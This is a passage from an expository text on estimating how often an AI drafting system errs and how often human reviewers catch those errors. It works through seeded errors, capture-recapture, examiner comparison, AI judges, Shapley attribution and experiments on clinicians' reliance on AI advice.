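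A large survey cannot make up for uncertainty about the test's accuracy. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, took a Spanish Covid survey of 61,075 people and assumed 5% had tested positive. The test's sensitivity could plausibly have been between 69.6% and 91.1%, and its specificity between 96.5% and 100%. Putting the ends of these ranges into the formula gives infection rates from 1.7% to 7.2%. An interval that treated the test's accuracy as known was far narrower than one that allowed for this uncertainty.

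Auditors also miss errors, and the office can correct their results in the same way. Missed errors make the estimate less precise even when the office knows exactly how common they are. A sample of 500 checks with a 60% catch rate estimates e about as precisely as 295 flawless checks.

### What a run of clean checks proves

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for samples that contain no errors. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit for its rate is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the probability of n operations in a row without the complication is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

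If 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate could therefore still be up to about 1%, or 100 wrong drafts a month in the benefits office. This limit assumes that the checkers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. If checkers catch 60% of errors, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

| Clean checks in a row | Upper limit if checkers catch everything | Upper limit if c = 60% | Chance of this run if e = 4% and c = 60% |
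|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |

A reviewer in this office would have a 30% chance of getting through 50 drafts without correcting anything, so a week without corrections is weak evidence that the AI has improved. A run without corrections is also weak evidence that rare kinds of error don't occur. For example, a random sample of 300 drafts has a 22% chance of containing no holiday-pay mistakes.

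### Samples chosen for risk

Many offices check the cases that look risky instead of a random sample. This finds more errors but distorts the estimated error rate. For example, a risk score might flag 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts, with errors in 200 of those (20%) and in 200 of the other 9,000 (2.2%). If checkers looked at 400 flagged drafts and 100 others, and caught every error, they would find about 82 errors in 500 drafts, or 16.4%, compared with 4% across all 10,000.

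The office can correct this if it drew the drafts at random within each group and recorded each group's chance of selection. A flagged draft had a 40% chance of selection, so it stands for 2.5 drafts. An unflagged draft had a 1 in 90 chance, so it stands for 90. The 80 errors among the flagged drafts then represent 200 errors, and the two or so among the unflagged drafts also represent about 200, which brings the estimate back to 4%.

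| How the office spends 500 checks | Errors found on average | Unweighted rate | Average weighted estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 20 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.9 |
| 400 flagged, 100 others | 82 | 16.4% | 4.0% | 1.3 |
| 116 flagged, 384 others | 32 | 6.3% | 4.0% | 0.7 |
| 500 flagged, no others | 100 | 20.0% | Impossible | – |

Weighting removes the bias but not the random sampling error. In the second design, each error found among the unflagged drafts adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. The checks have a one in ten chance of finding no errors there, and the estimate would then be about 2%. The third design gives the smallest standard error by making the number of checks in each group proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its error rate. The office has to guess p in advance or measure it in a pilot. If a pilot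 finds no errors in a group, Farahat uses the 3/n limit for p, because a value of zero would give that group no further checks.

If the office checks only flagged drafts, weighting cannot help, because the others had no chance of selection. It cannot help either if reviewers pick cases by instinct, because nobody knows what chance each case had. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of error rates consistent with the checked cases, assuming nothing about the rest. With 100 errors in 500 flagged drafts and 9,500 drafts unchecked, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 96%. The same calculation would give almost as wide a range for a random sample, but the office can generalise from a random sample because every draft had a known chance of selection.

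Choi and colleagues also tested how well sampling by group works when the grouping is unreliable. They grouped a model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by its reported confidence, which was often badly wrong, then simulated thousands of audits of 200 answers each. The estimates were close to unbiased, because confidence was used only to form the groups. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. It rose to 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks, which is worse than the 2.8 points expected from drawing 200 answers at random without grouping.

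Lawyers use software to search large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, they read a random sample of those it set aside as irrelevant. This check is called an elusion test.

The sample needed to estimate the undetected error rate may have to be large. Of Farahat's 35,618 job advertisements, 28,500 had neither a "remote" label from the AI nor a remote-work keyword. Readers examined 336 of these and found no remote jobs, which put the share of remote jobs in the group below 0.9%. The group could still contain about 250 remote jobs. Before a second round of reading, the upper limit was 3.3%, high enough to change one of the main results noticeably.

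### Whether misses or false alarms matter more

An AI that flags cases can miss one it should have flagged or flag one it should not have. A pilot audit of both flagged and unflagged cases can show which kind of mistake reduces the accuracy of a particular estimate more.

Farahat estimated how much more remote jobs paid than comparable on-site ones. The gap was about 9% using the AI's labels and about 16% using employers' own entries. Removing the AI's false alarms lowered the estimate to 8%, but removing its misses raised it to between 16% and 17%. The misses were numerous and also unrepresentative. The AI tended to overlook remote jobs that mentioned remote work only once in a long advertisement, and those jobs paid more. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

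In a pilot of 350 advertisements, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. This was enough to show that further reading should focus on the unflagged advertisements. Farahat then improved the labels with a rule about the job's location, which recovered many of the missed jobs. With the improved labels, the pilot estimate was 51%, with an interval from 13% to 84%, so it made sense to keep reading both flagged and unflagged advertisements.

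The bias from AI labelling errors depends on which cases the AI misses as well as how many. In Farahat's example, 3% of cases are truly positive and the AI misses half of them. If the misses are random, they must outnumber false alarms by about 33 to 1 to cause half the bias. If the missed cases differ from the caught ones by half the size of the effect under study, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough. A benefits office could face the same problem if it used AI labels to compare payments to self-employed and employed claimants.

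A small pilot may not show whether misses or false alarms are the larger problem. In one simulated test of Farahat's method, 400 cases yielded only four misses, and the result was inconclusive. With 1,500 cases, the method correctly identified false alarms as the larger problem.

### Measuring the catch rate with known errors

Seeded errors are one way to estimate the catch rate, c. If reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded errors, c is about 60%, and the 12 real errors they found suggest that 20 were present. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends occasionally injecting errors into AI outputs and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

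The method works only if seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Someone who has to invent 50 mistakes will probably swap digits or change dates, because these changes are easy to make. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of such slips but only 31% of misapplied rules. If the office seeded only slips and measured a catch rate of 82%, it would estimate the AI's error rate at 2.9%.

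A better approach is to seed both kinds of error and correct for each one's detection rate separately. If 9 of the 12 corrections in the log were slips and 3 were misapplied rules, the estimate would be 9/0.82 + 3/0.31, or about 21 errors in 500 drafts (4.1%). The office could also use as seeds wrong drafts that the AI produced and an audit later uncovered. These would be more realistic, but they would still exclude errors that auditors never find.

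Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. Adding 50 wrong drafts to a month's 500 would raise the share of errors from 4% to nearly 13%, and the search experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Spreading the 50 seeds over ten months would raise the share only to 5%. The office must also remove the seeds before they take effect.

The American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), once withheld evidence from its examiners to measure what share of real errors they caught. In a 1976 study, examiners audited tax returns without seeing the documents in which employers, banks and others had reported the taxpayers' income, and the agency then compared the results with those documents. For every dollar of unreported income the examiners found, they missed another $2.28, according to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax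 Years 2014–2016*. They therefore caught about 30% of the unreported income.

A benefits office could do something similar by hiding payroll records from reviewers in a random set of cases and checking the records afterwards. The office could then estimate how often reviewers miss errors that payroll records reveal, but not how often they overlook a missing disability supplement.

### Two independent readers

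Another method needs no known errors. Two people check the same 1,000 drafts without consulting each other. The first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 12 in common, so together they have found 32 different errors.

The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 24 errors, or half. If the second reader also found half of all errors, the 20 they found imply a total of 40. The general formula is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each reader found and m is the number that both found. Here it gives 24 × 20 / 12 = 40, which means 8 errors escaped both readers and the error rate is 4%. Biologists use the formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies it to people inspecting software for defects.

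The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With the same 24 and 20 errors, an overlap of 10 would give a total of 48, and an overlap of 15 would give 32. Someone also has to confirm that each reported error is real. If each reader wrongly reported five correct drafts as errors, with none in common, the formula would give about 60 errors.

More fundamentally, the readers must work independently, and every error must be equally easy for a given reader to find. These conditions fail when both readers have the same blind spot. For example, 10 of the 40 errors might come from a misreading of the holiday-pay rule that both readers learned from the same training manual, so neither would notice them. If the readers still find 24 and 20 of the other 30, they will have about 16 in common, and the formula gives 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. The office would conclude that both readers had missed only 2 errors, when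 the true number is 12.

The high overlap would make the work look reliable. Errors that are merely difficult for everyone to find cause a milder version of the same problem. If half of the 40 errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, each reader finds about 24 and they share about 18. The estimate is then 32 instead of 40.

Readers with different training are less likely to have the same blind spots. But if one concentrates on income and the other on housing costs, they will find few of the same errors and the formula will overestimate the total. A language model could serve as one of the readers, as in Farahat's audit, but a model that also drafted the decisions would probably repeat many of its own mistakes.

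### Differences between examiners

Often only one person examines each case. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a way to estimate missed errors from differences between examiners. If several examiners receive comparable cases and some consistently find more errors, the others have presumably missed some.

Suppose five of the office's reviewers each check 1,000 randomly assigned drafts, of which about 40 are wrong. They correct 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of them, an average of 2.4% of drafts. Using the best reviewer's rate to estimate the AI's error rate gives 3.2%, which assumes that this reviewer catches every error. The reviewer misses one in five, so the estimate closes only half of the gap between 2.4% and the true 4%.

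The IRS uses a more elaborate version to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. One part of its model estimates how likely each type of income is to be under-reported and by how much. Another estimates how likely an examiner is to detect the under-reporting, based on the examiner's job type, experience and identity. The model usually includes an examiner individually only if they have done at least 15 audits involving the same kind of income. The agency then adjusts the results to estimate what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found.

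In the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of annual tax lost because individuals under-reported what they owed, from $145 billion to $278 billion for 2014 to 2016. The estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion for sole proprietors, and from $4 billion to $18 billion for capital gains. A single catch rate for all types of income would hide these differences.

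When Feinstein first applied the method to tax audits, the result was close to what the IRS had assumed after its 1976 study. The agreement is encouraging because the methods use different evidence. The 1976 study checked audits against withheld documents, while Feinstein compared examiners with one another.

The method still cannot reveal what every examiner misses. GAO describes a pilot in which specialists in the finances of very wealthy people and the usual examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. In the first results, the specialists generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did. If the usual examiners never detect those problems, comparing one usual examiner's findings with another's will not reveal them.

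The estimate can also be too high. An examiner who wrongly reports many errors seems better at finding them than a cautious colleague, and the model may raise everyone's results to match. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* warns that the method may magnify findings that taxpayers later overturn on appeal. A benefits office should therefore use only corrections that someone other than the examiner has confirmed.

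Comparing the reviewers would take a long time. If five reviewers share 500 drafts a month, the strongest in the example makes about three corrections a month and the weakest between one and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each reviewer would need ten months to check 1,000 drafts. The office would also have to assign cases at random, because a reviewer who gets the difficult claims will find more errors without being more careful.

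### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI could judge every draft at little cost, and the office could then correct for the judge's mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula. People would still have to check some drafts to measure how often the judge rejects wrong drafts and how often it rejects correct ones.

Choi and colleagues compared this with having people audit answers directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated how many human checks each approach would need for the same precision. Using a judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings on the text benchmark, and in none on the benchmark with images.

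A judge can be accurate overall and still be of little use for estimating the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring the judge's mistakes would have taken four times as many human checks as a direct audit. Most answers were correct, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would have scored well, but the formula depends on how much more often a judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones.

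In the benefits office, a judge might reject 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. Each month it would reject 320 wrong drafts and 480 correct ones, or 8% of all drafts. The formula converts that 8% into the true error rate of 4%, but only if the office knows the 5% precisely. If the office assumed that the judge rejected 4% of correct drafts, it would estimate the error rate at 5.3%, and if it assumed 6%, at 2.7%. By Choi and colleagues' formula, this judge would require more than twice as many human checks as a direct audit. To require no more checks than a direct audit, it could wrongly reject at most about 2% of correct drafts.

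These calculations favour the judge because they leave out the work of finding wrong drafts to test it on. With an error rate of 4%, people would have to check about 1,250 random drafts to find 50 wrong ones, even if they caught every error. Those checks would already give the office a direct estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

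## Separating model error from reviewer behaviour

Once the office has estimated e and c, its managers may ask whether to improve the model or the reviewing. If reviewers never spoil a correct draft, the office makes N·e·(1 − r·c) silent errors a month, and the answer depends largely on the review rate, r.

Lowering the model's error rate e by 1% always lowers the number of silent errors by 1%. Raising the reviewers' catch rate c by 1%, from 60% to 60.6%, lowers that number by rc/(1 − rc)%, where r is the share of drafts reviewed. At the office's 5% review rate, the higher catch rate prevents only 0.03% of silent errors, or about one every eight months. If the office reviewed every draft, the same increase would prevent 1.5% of the silent errors that remained, or 2.4 a month.

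| Review rate | Silent errors a month | Fall if e drops by 1% | Fall if c rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 388 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 280 | 1% | 0.43% |
| 83% | 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 160 | 1% | 1.5% |

These figures leave out cost. Lowering e by 1% may take far more work than raising c by 1%.

### Dividing the credit for an improvement

Suppose a new model cuts e from 4% to 2%, and training raises c from 60% to 90%. At a 5% review rate, silent errors fall from 388 to 191 a month, a drop of 197. The model accounts for 194 of these and the training for 3 if the model came first, or 191 and 6 if the training came first.

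The Shapley method, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. It credits the model with avoiding 192.5 of the 197 errors and the reviewers with avoiding 4.5. If the office reviewed every draft, the same two changes would avoid 140 errors, and the reviewers would get most of the credit.

| Review rate | Silent errors before and after | If the model came first | If the training came first | Shapley average |
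|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 388, then 191 | Model 194, reviewers 3 | Model 191, reviewers 6 | Model 192.5, reviewers 4.5 |
| 100% | 160, then 20 | Model 80, reviewers 60 | Model 20, reviewers 120 | Model 50, reviewers 90 |

The result also depends on which changes the office counts. If it introduced the new model and the training and also increased review from 5% of drafts to all of them, silent errors would fall from 388 to 20. Averaged over the six possible orders of these three changes, the wider review accounts for 209 of the 368 avoided errors, the model for 116.5 and the training for 42.5.

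### Why blame has no single share

Dividing the blame for existing errors is harder than dividing the credit for a change. If the office reviewed every draft, a perfect model would prevent all 160 silent errors a month, and so would perfect reviewers. Each error occurred because the model wrote a wrong draft and a reviewer missed it, so either could be blamed for all of them.

The Shapley method can make the shares add up. With a perfect model and perfect reviewers as the baseline, it assigns 80 errors to the model and 80 to the reviewers. But it would split the errors equally whatever the values of e and c, even if the model were excellent and the reviewers careless, so the split doesn't show which of them performed worse.

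At a 5% review rate, the managers share the blame too, because they decided to leave 380 of the 388 errors unreviewed.

The shares of credit also depend on whether we measure the proportional reduction in errors or count the errors avoided, and both are valid. In the office that reviews everything, the new model and the training together cut silent errors from 160 to 20, which is three halvings. The model accounts for one halving and the training for two, whichever comes first. The model therefore gets a third of the credit for the proportional reduction, compared with 36% when the office counts avoided errors.

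Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each input. Suppose the office knows only that e is between 3% and 5% and c is between 30% and 90%, with all values in each range equally likely. For each possible value of c, the office averages the number of silent errors over all the values of e. The variance of those averages is c's contribution, and the office calculates e's contribution in the same way.

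If the office reviewed every draft, c would account for about 88% of the variance and e for 10%, with the rest due to the two varying together. At a 5% review rate, e would account for more than 99%.

These percentages depend on how wide the ranges are. If the office that reviews everything narrowed the range for c to 55–65% by measuring it more precisely, c's share of the variance would fall to 20%, although the reviewers had not changed. If the office knew that c was exactly 10%, c would contribute nothing to the variance, even though reviewers were missing nine errors in ten. The analysis is useful for deciding which rate to measure next, but not for assigning responsibility for the errors.

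### Designs that separate the two

To see how reviewers respond to an AI, researchers need to measure final accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. In the office's notation, reviewers' accuracy is 1 − f when the draft is right and c when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·c. With the office's figures, overall accuracy is 98.4%, and halving the catch rate would lower it only to 97.2%.

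Measuring these rates still leaves open whether reviewers would have done better without the AI. Four designs supply different parts of the answer.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The model error rate, e | How people respond to the errors |
| Person alone | Which cases people find hard | How the AI's answer changes their judgement |
| Person with AI | c and f | Whether people would have been right without the AI |
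| Person with AI whose answers researchers make right or wrong at random | The effect of a wrong answer on otherwise similar cases | How people behave when errors are rare |

The skin-lesion data from Wies and colleagues combine the first three designs.

| | Cases the AI got right (1,212) | Cases the AI got wrong (296) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone were right | 70.4% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
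| Clinicians with the AI's advice were right | 82.0% | 34.1% | 72.6% |

After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians were wrong in 195 of the cases that the AI got wrong. They had already been wrong on their own in 131 of these, and changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in the other 64. A catch rate of 34% therefore does not mean that the AI misled clinicians in the remaining 66% of cases.

Some of those 64 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, because the clinicians made their two judgements at least two weeks apart. They switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 7% of the time when the AI agreed with the correct diagnosis and 44% of the time when it disagreed, so the advice probably explains most of the 64.

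Overall, the advice raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points on cases the AI got right and lowered it by 15.2 points on cases the AI got wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the advice would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than 43% of the time.

The average does not show the large differences between clinicians. With advice, wrong diagnoses rose from 26 to 38 among the 15 best clinicians and fell from 145 to 99 among the 20 weakest. But each clinician judged only about 14 lesions, so luck probably put some of them in these groups, and those clinicians would have moved towards the average on a second reading even without the AI.

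### Missed cancers in a pathology experiment

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis. The order of the two readings was random, and they were at least two weeks apart. To establish the correct diagnoses, two other experts had examined the slides independently, then discussed those on which they disagreed.

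The pathologists made 920 readings with the AI, 312 of them on slides that contained invasive cancer. They missed the cancer in 35 of those 312 readings (11%). In 19 of the 35, the AI had also missed it. In the other 16 (the paper's text counts 15), the AI had identified the cancer, but the pathologist diagnosed a less serious, precancerous condition.

The AI missed the cancer on six slides, which the eight pathologists read 48 times in all. They caught the mistake in 29 of those readings (60%). On the remaining cancer slides, they overrode a correct AI diagnosis in 16 of 264 readings (6%). Because all the AI's misses came from six slides, the 60% could easily differ with another set of biopsies.

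The AI probably did not cause most of the 19 shared misses. In 14 of them, the pathologists also missed the cancer when they read without the AI. They had diagnosed it correctly on their own in the other 5.

In the unassisted readings, the pathologists missed about 54 cancers, compared with 35 when they used the AI. At least 5 of those 35 were cancers they caught when reading alone, so with the AI they must have caught at least 24 that they missed alone. Some of these changes may reflect chance differences between two readings of the same slide.

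### Experiments that vary the quality of the advice

Cases that an AI gets wrong may differ in other ways from those it gets right, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wrong advice. Researchers can address this by choosing the advice themselves or by comparing people's decisions with and without the AI on the same cases.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the researchers who ran the study, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated how concerned they were about 10 intensive-care patients. They did this without AI, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the estimate and the notes.

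The researchers measured how much more concerned participants were about patients who had emergencies than about those who did not. On this measure, participants did 53% to 67% better than when working alone if the AI's estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse if they were most misleading. A score 100% worse means participants were equally concerned about both groups, and anything beyond that means they were more concerned about the patients without emergencies.

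Case difficulty does not explain the drop, because participants working alone easily handled cases on which the algorithm performed poorly. AI Frontiers also reports that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. The researchers attribute the drop to a change in how participants assessed patients, rather than to a lack of effort.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, 10 with a correct recommendation and 11 with an incorrect one. Participants accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

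Participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. An office that asks its reviewers how much they trust each draft would therefore not learn how many wrong drafts they approve. The rejection rates are slightly uncertain because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Nobody judged the cases without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of the accepted errors the participants would have made alone.

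Wrong advice also affects specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

A study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed wounds compared accuracy with and without AI advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten (Tajima, 2026, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*). Wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved on their own (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*).

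Some designs make it impossible to separate the AI's accuracy from the participant's. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then always recommended the other one. The AI was therefore right exactly when the participant had been wrong. The experiment can show who changes their mind, but not how people would respond to a more accurate AI.

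### Separating accuracy from reliance

Researchers define "over-reliance" differently. Under the traditional definition, anyone who accepts wrong AI advice over-relies on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares this with newer definitions that also depend on the person's initial decision. Under those definitions, the 64 abandoned diagnoses in the skin-lesion data differ from the 131 that were wrong from the start.

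*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person follows it on 7. If those are the 7 it got right, all 10 final answers are correct. If the person instead follows it on 4 right answers and all 3 wrong ones, only 4 are correct.

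Opposite behaviours can also produce the same accuracy. With this AI, a person could be right 60% of the time by following it on 30% of questions, all of which it answered correctly, or by following it on 90% and rejecting only correct answers. If a change to the screen moved people from one pattern to the other, their accuracy would stay the same, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the change in behaviour.

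In the benefits office, a log showing 12 changes among 500 drafts has the same ambiguity. If each draft simply awarded or refused a benefit, a reviewer who changed 12 wrong drafts would leave 8 wrong decisions. A reviewer who changed 12 drafts at random would, on average, correct about half an error, introduce between 11 and 12 new ones and leave about 31 wrong decisions. Both reviewers would follow the AI 97.6% of the time.

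Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that people cannot improve on an AI's accuracy if they override it more than twice as often as it is wrong. For the office's model, that limit is 8% of drafts. Staying below the limit does not guarantee an improvement. In an earlier experiment that they reanalyse, the AI was right 67% of the time. People followed it in 86% of cases and were right 61.5% of the time. If they had chosen at random which 86% of cases to follow it in, they would have been right about 63% of the time.

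Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate how much accuracy people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. They define reliance as the chance that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no claims. The AI is right about 54 of the 60 claims with typed documents, but only 8 of the 40 with handwritten ones. Always following the AI would give 62 correct decisions. Following it only on the 60 claims with typed documents would give 86, so the ideal reliance level is 60%.

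A reviewer who follows the AI on 50 typed and 20 handwritten claims would get about 66 right, 20 fewer than the ideal. Another reviewer who also followed it 70 times, but on all 60 typed claims and only 10 handwritten ones, would get 80 right. The first reviewer therefore loses 6 correct decisions by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 14 by following it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss.

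They applied this method to an experiment with questions from the American law-school admission test. The original researchers had suggested that explanations did not improve accuracy because they made people rely on the AI too much. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the lost accuracy came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much, but showing them when it was likely to fail might have.

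This estimate may exaggerate the discrimination loss. Every question was different, so the ideal decision-maker in the main analysis effectively knew whether the person or the AI tended to be right on each one. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version of the analysis that grouped similar cases. Like other measures of reliance, theirs leaves out mistakes that the person and the AI share.

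### A fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues separate model error from participants' behaviour in their fact-checking experiment without asking anyone to judge a statement twice. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, then decided for themselves whether it was. The researchers adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

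V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Overall accuracy is the average of V(x), weighted by how often the AI gives each estimate. A better model changes the weights by giving more estimates close to 0% or 100%, while better fact-checkers raise V(x). Economists call a quantity like V a sufficient statistic because, under certain assumptions, it contains all the information about people's behaviour that a designer needs. The main assumption here is that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how the screen presents it.

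To measure V, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with estimates from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o's estimate favoured neither answer, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

The researchers then used V to predict how other arrangements would perform and tested them on new participants.

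| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate were one percentage point less accurate than the AI alone. Their gains on statements where the AI was unsure were smaller than their losses on statements where it was confident. When the statements were divided between people and the AI, hiding the AI's estimate from people lowered accuracy only from 74.9% to 74.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work.

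The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest difference was for people without the estimate, who did better than the predicted 67.3%. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because people also find it easier to judge statements on which the AI is confident, which slightly violates their assumption.

The researchers also examined why people gave the AI too little weight. Under some further assumptions, they estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgement would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. If benefits reviewers were similar, showing them how often their own overrides were wrong would help more than telling them how accurate the AI is. Professional radiologists showed the opposite pattern in earlier research, so an office would have to test its own staff.

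### Whether a better model leaves the catch rate unchanged

The formula N·e·(1 − r·c) gives the correct number of silent errors for a given month's values of e and c. But the elasticities and the Shapley example rely on the assumption that the office can change e without changing c, and there are reasons to doubt that it can.

People and AI often struggle with the same cases, as they did in the skin-lesion data and the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The overlap was weaker in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between the AI's estimates and people's own assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The nurses did well on some cases that the algorithm handled poorly, so the overlap varies by task.

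If an improved model first eliminates the errors that are easiest to catch, the errors that remain will be harder to catch. Suppose half of the office's wrong drafts contain slips, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half contain misapplied rules, which they catch 30% of the time. The catch rate, c, is then 60%. A new model makes no slips but misapplies rules as often as before, so the error rate, e, halves to 2% and c falls to 30%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but a manager who compared the two catch rates would think they had become much worse.

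If the office reviewed every draft, its silent errors would fall only from 160 to 140, while the formula predicts a fall to 80 with a constant catch rate. At a 5% review rate, assuming a constant catch rate would hardly matter, because silent errors would fall from 388 to 197 and the formula predicts 194. But corrections in the log would drop from 12 to 3 a month, so someone reading it could conclude that the model's error rate had fallen by three quarters when it had only halved. Giving reviewers the same set of seeded errors before and after the change would show whether their catch rate had changed.

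People may also check a better model less carefully. In one experiment analysed by Tajima, online workers predicted the results of speed dates with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate.

The formula predicts that a beginner doing a moderately complex task will follow 77% of an AI's recommendations if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 80% if it is right 90% of the time. Tajima's simplest model assumes that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice and are always correct when they reject it. Under these assumptions, the catch rate falls from 23% to 20% as the AI improves, but the final error rate also falls, from 15.4% to 8.0%. If people still followed 77% of the recommendations, the final error rate would be only slightly lower, at 7.7%.

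Following a better AI more often can reduce errors, because people also make mistakes when they reject its advice. Tajima's fuller model gives the final error rate as R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p), where R is how often people follow the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is their accuracy when they decide for themselves. If p is 70%, improving the AI from 80% to 90% accuracy lowers the error rate from 22.3% to 14.1%, partly because people follow it more often. If they followed it only as often as before, the rate would fall to 14.6%.

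These calculations are illustrative because Tajima used only nine data points, none from nurses, and assumed the effects of experience and task complexity. Tajima tested those assumptions by varying them one at a time and all together.

The evidence that confident advice reduces effort is more direct. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when its rating leaned neither way. However, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's ratings hardly reduced the quality of people's own judgements overall. The clearest drop was for statements the AI rated probably false, where people's own information would have led them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

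A better model can also make people's involvement harmful without any change in their behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues kept their measured V and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The AI's accuracy on its own rose from 73.3% to 86.4%. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's estimate, they would be right 74.1% of the time with the older model and 83.0% with the newer one. Their involvement would therefore raise accuracy by 0.8 points with the older model but lower it by 3.4 points with the newer one.

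The researchers did not test the newer model with participants, who might respond differently to it. They checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 of them the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. The newer model's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and the harm from overriding it may be larger.

### Causes behind reviewer behaviour

Reviewers may not be the cause of a low catch rate. The rate also depends on how much time they have, what the screen shows and how hard the evidence is to check. Parasuraman and colleagues, for example, found complacency only in people who had other tasks to do.

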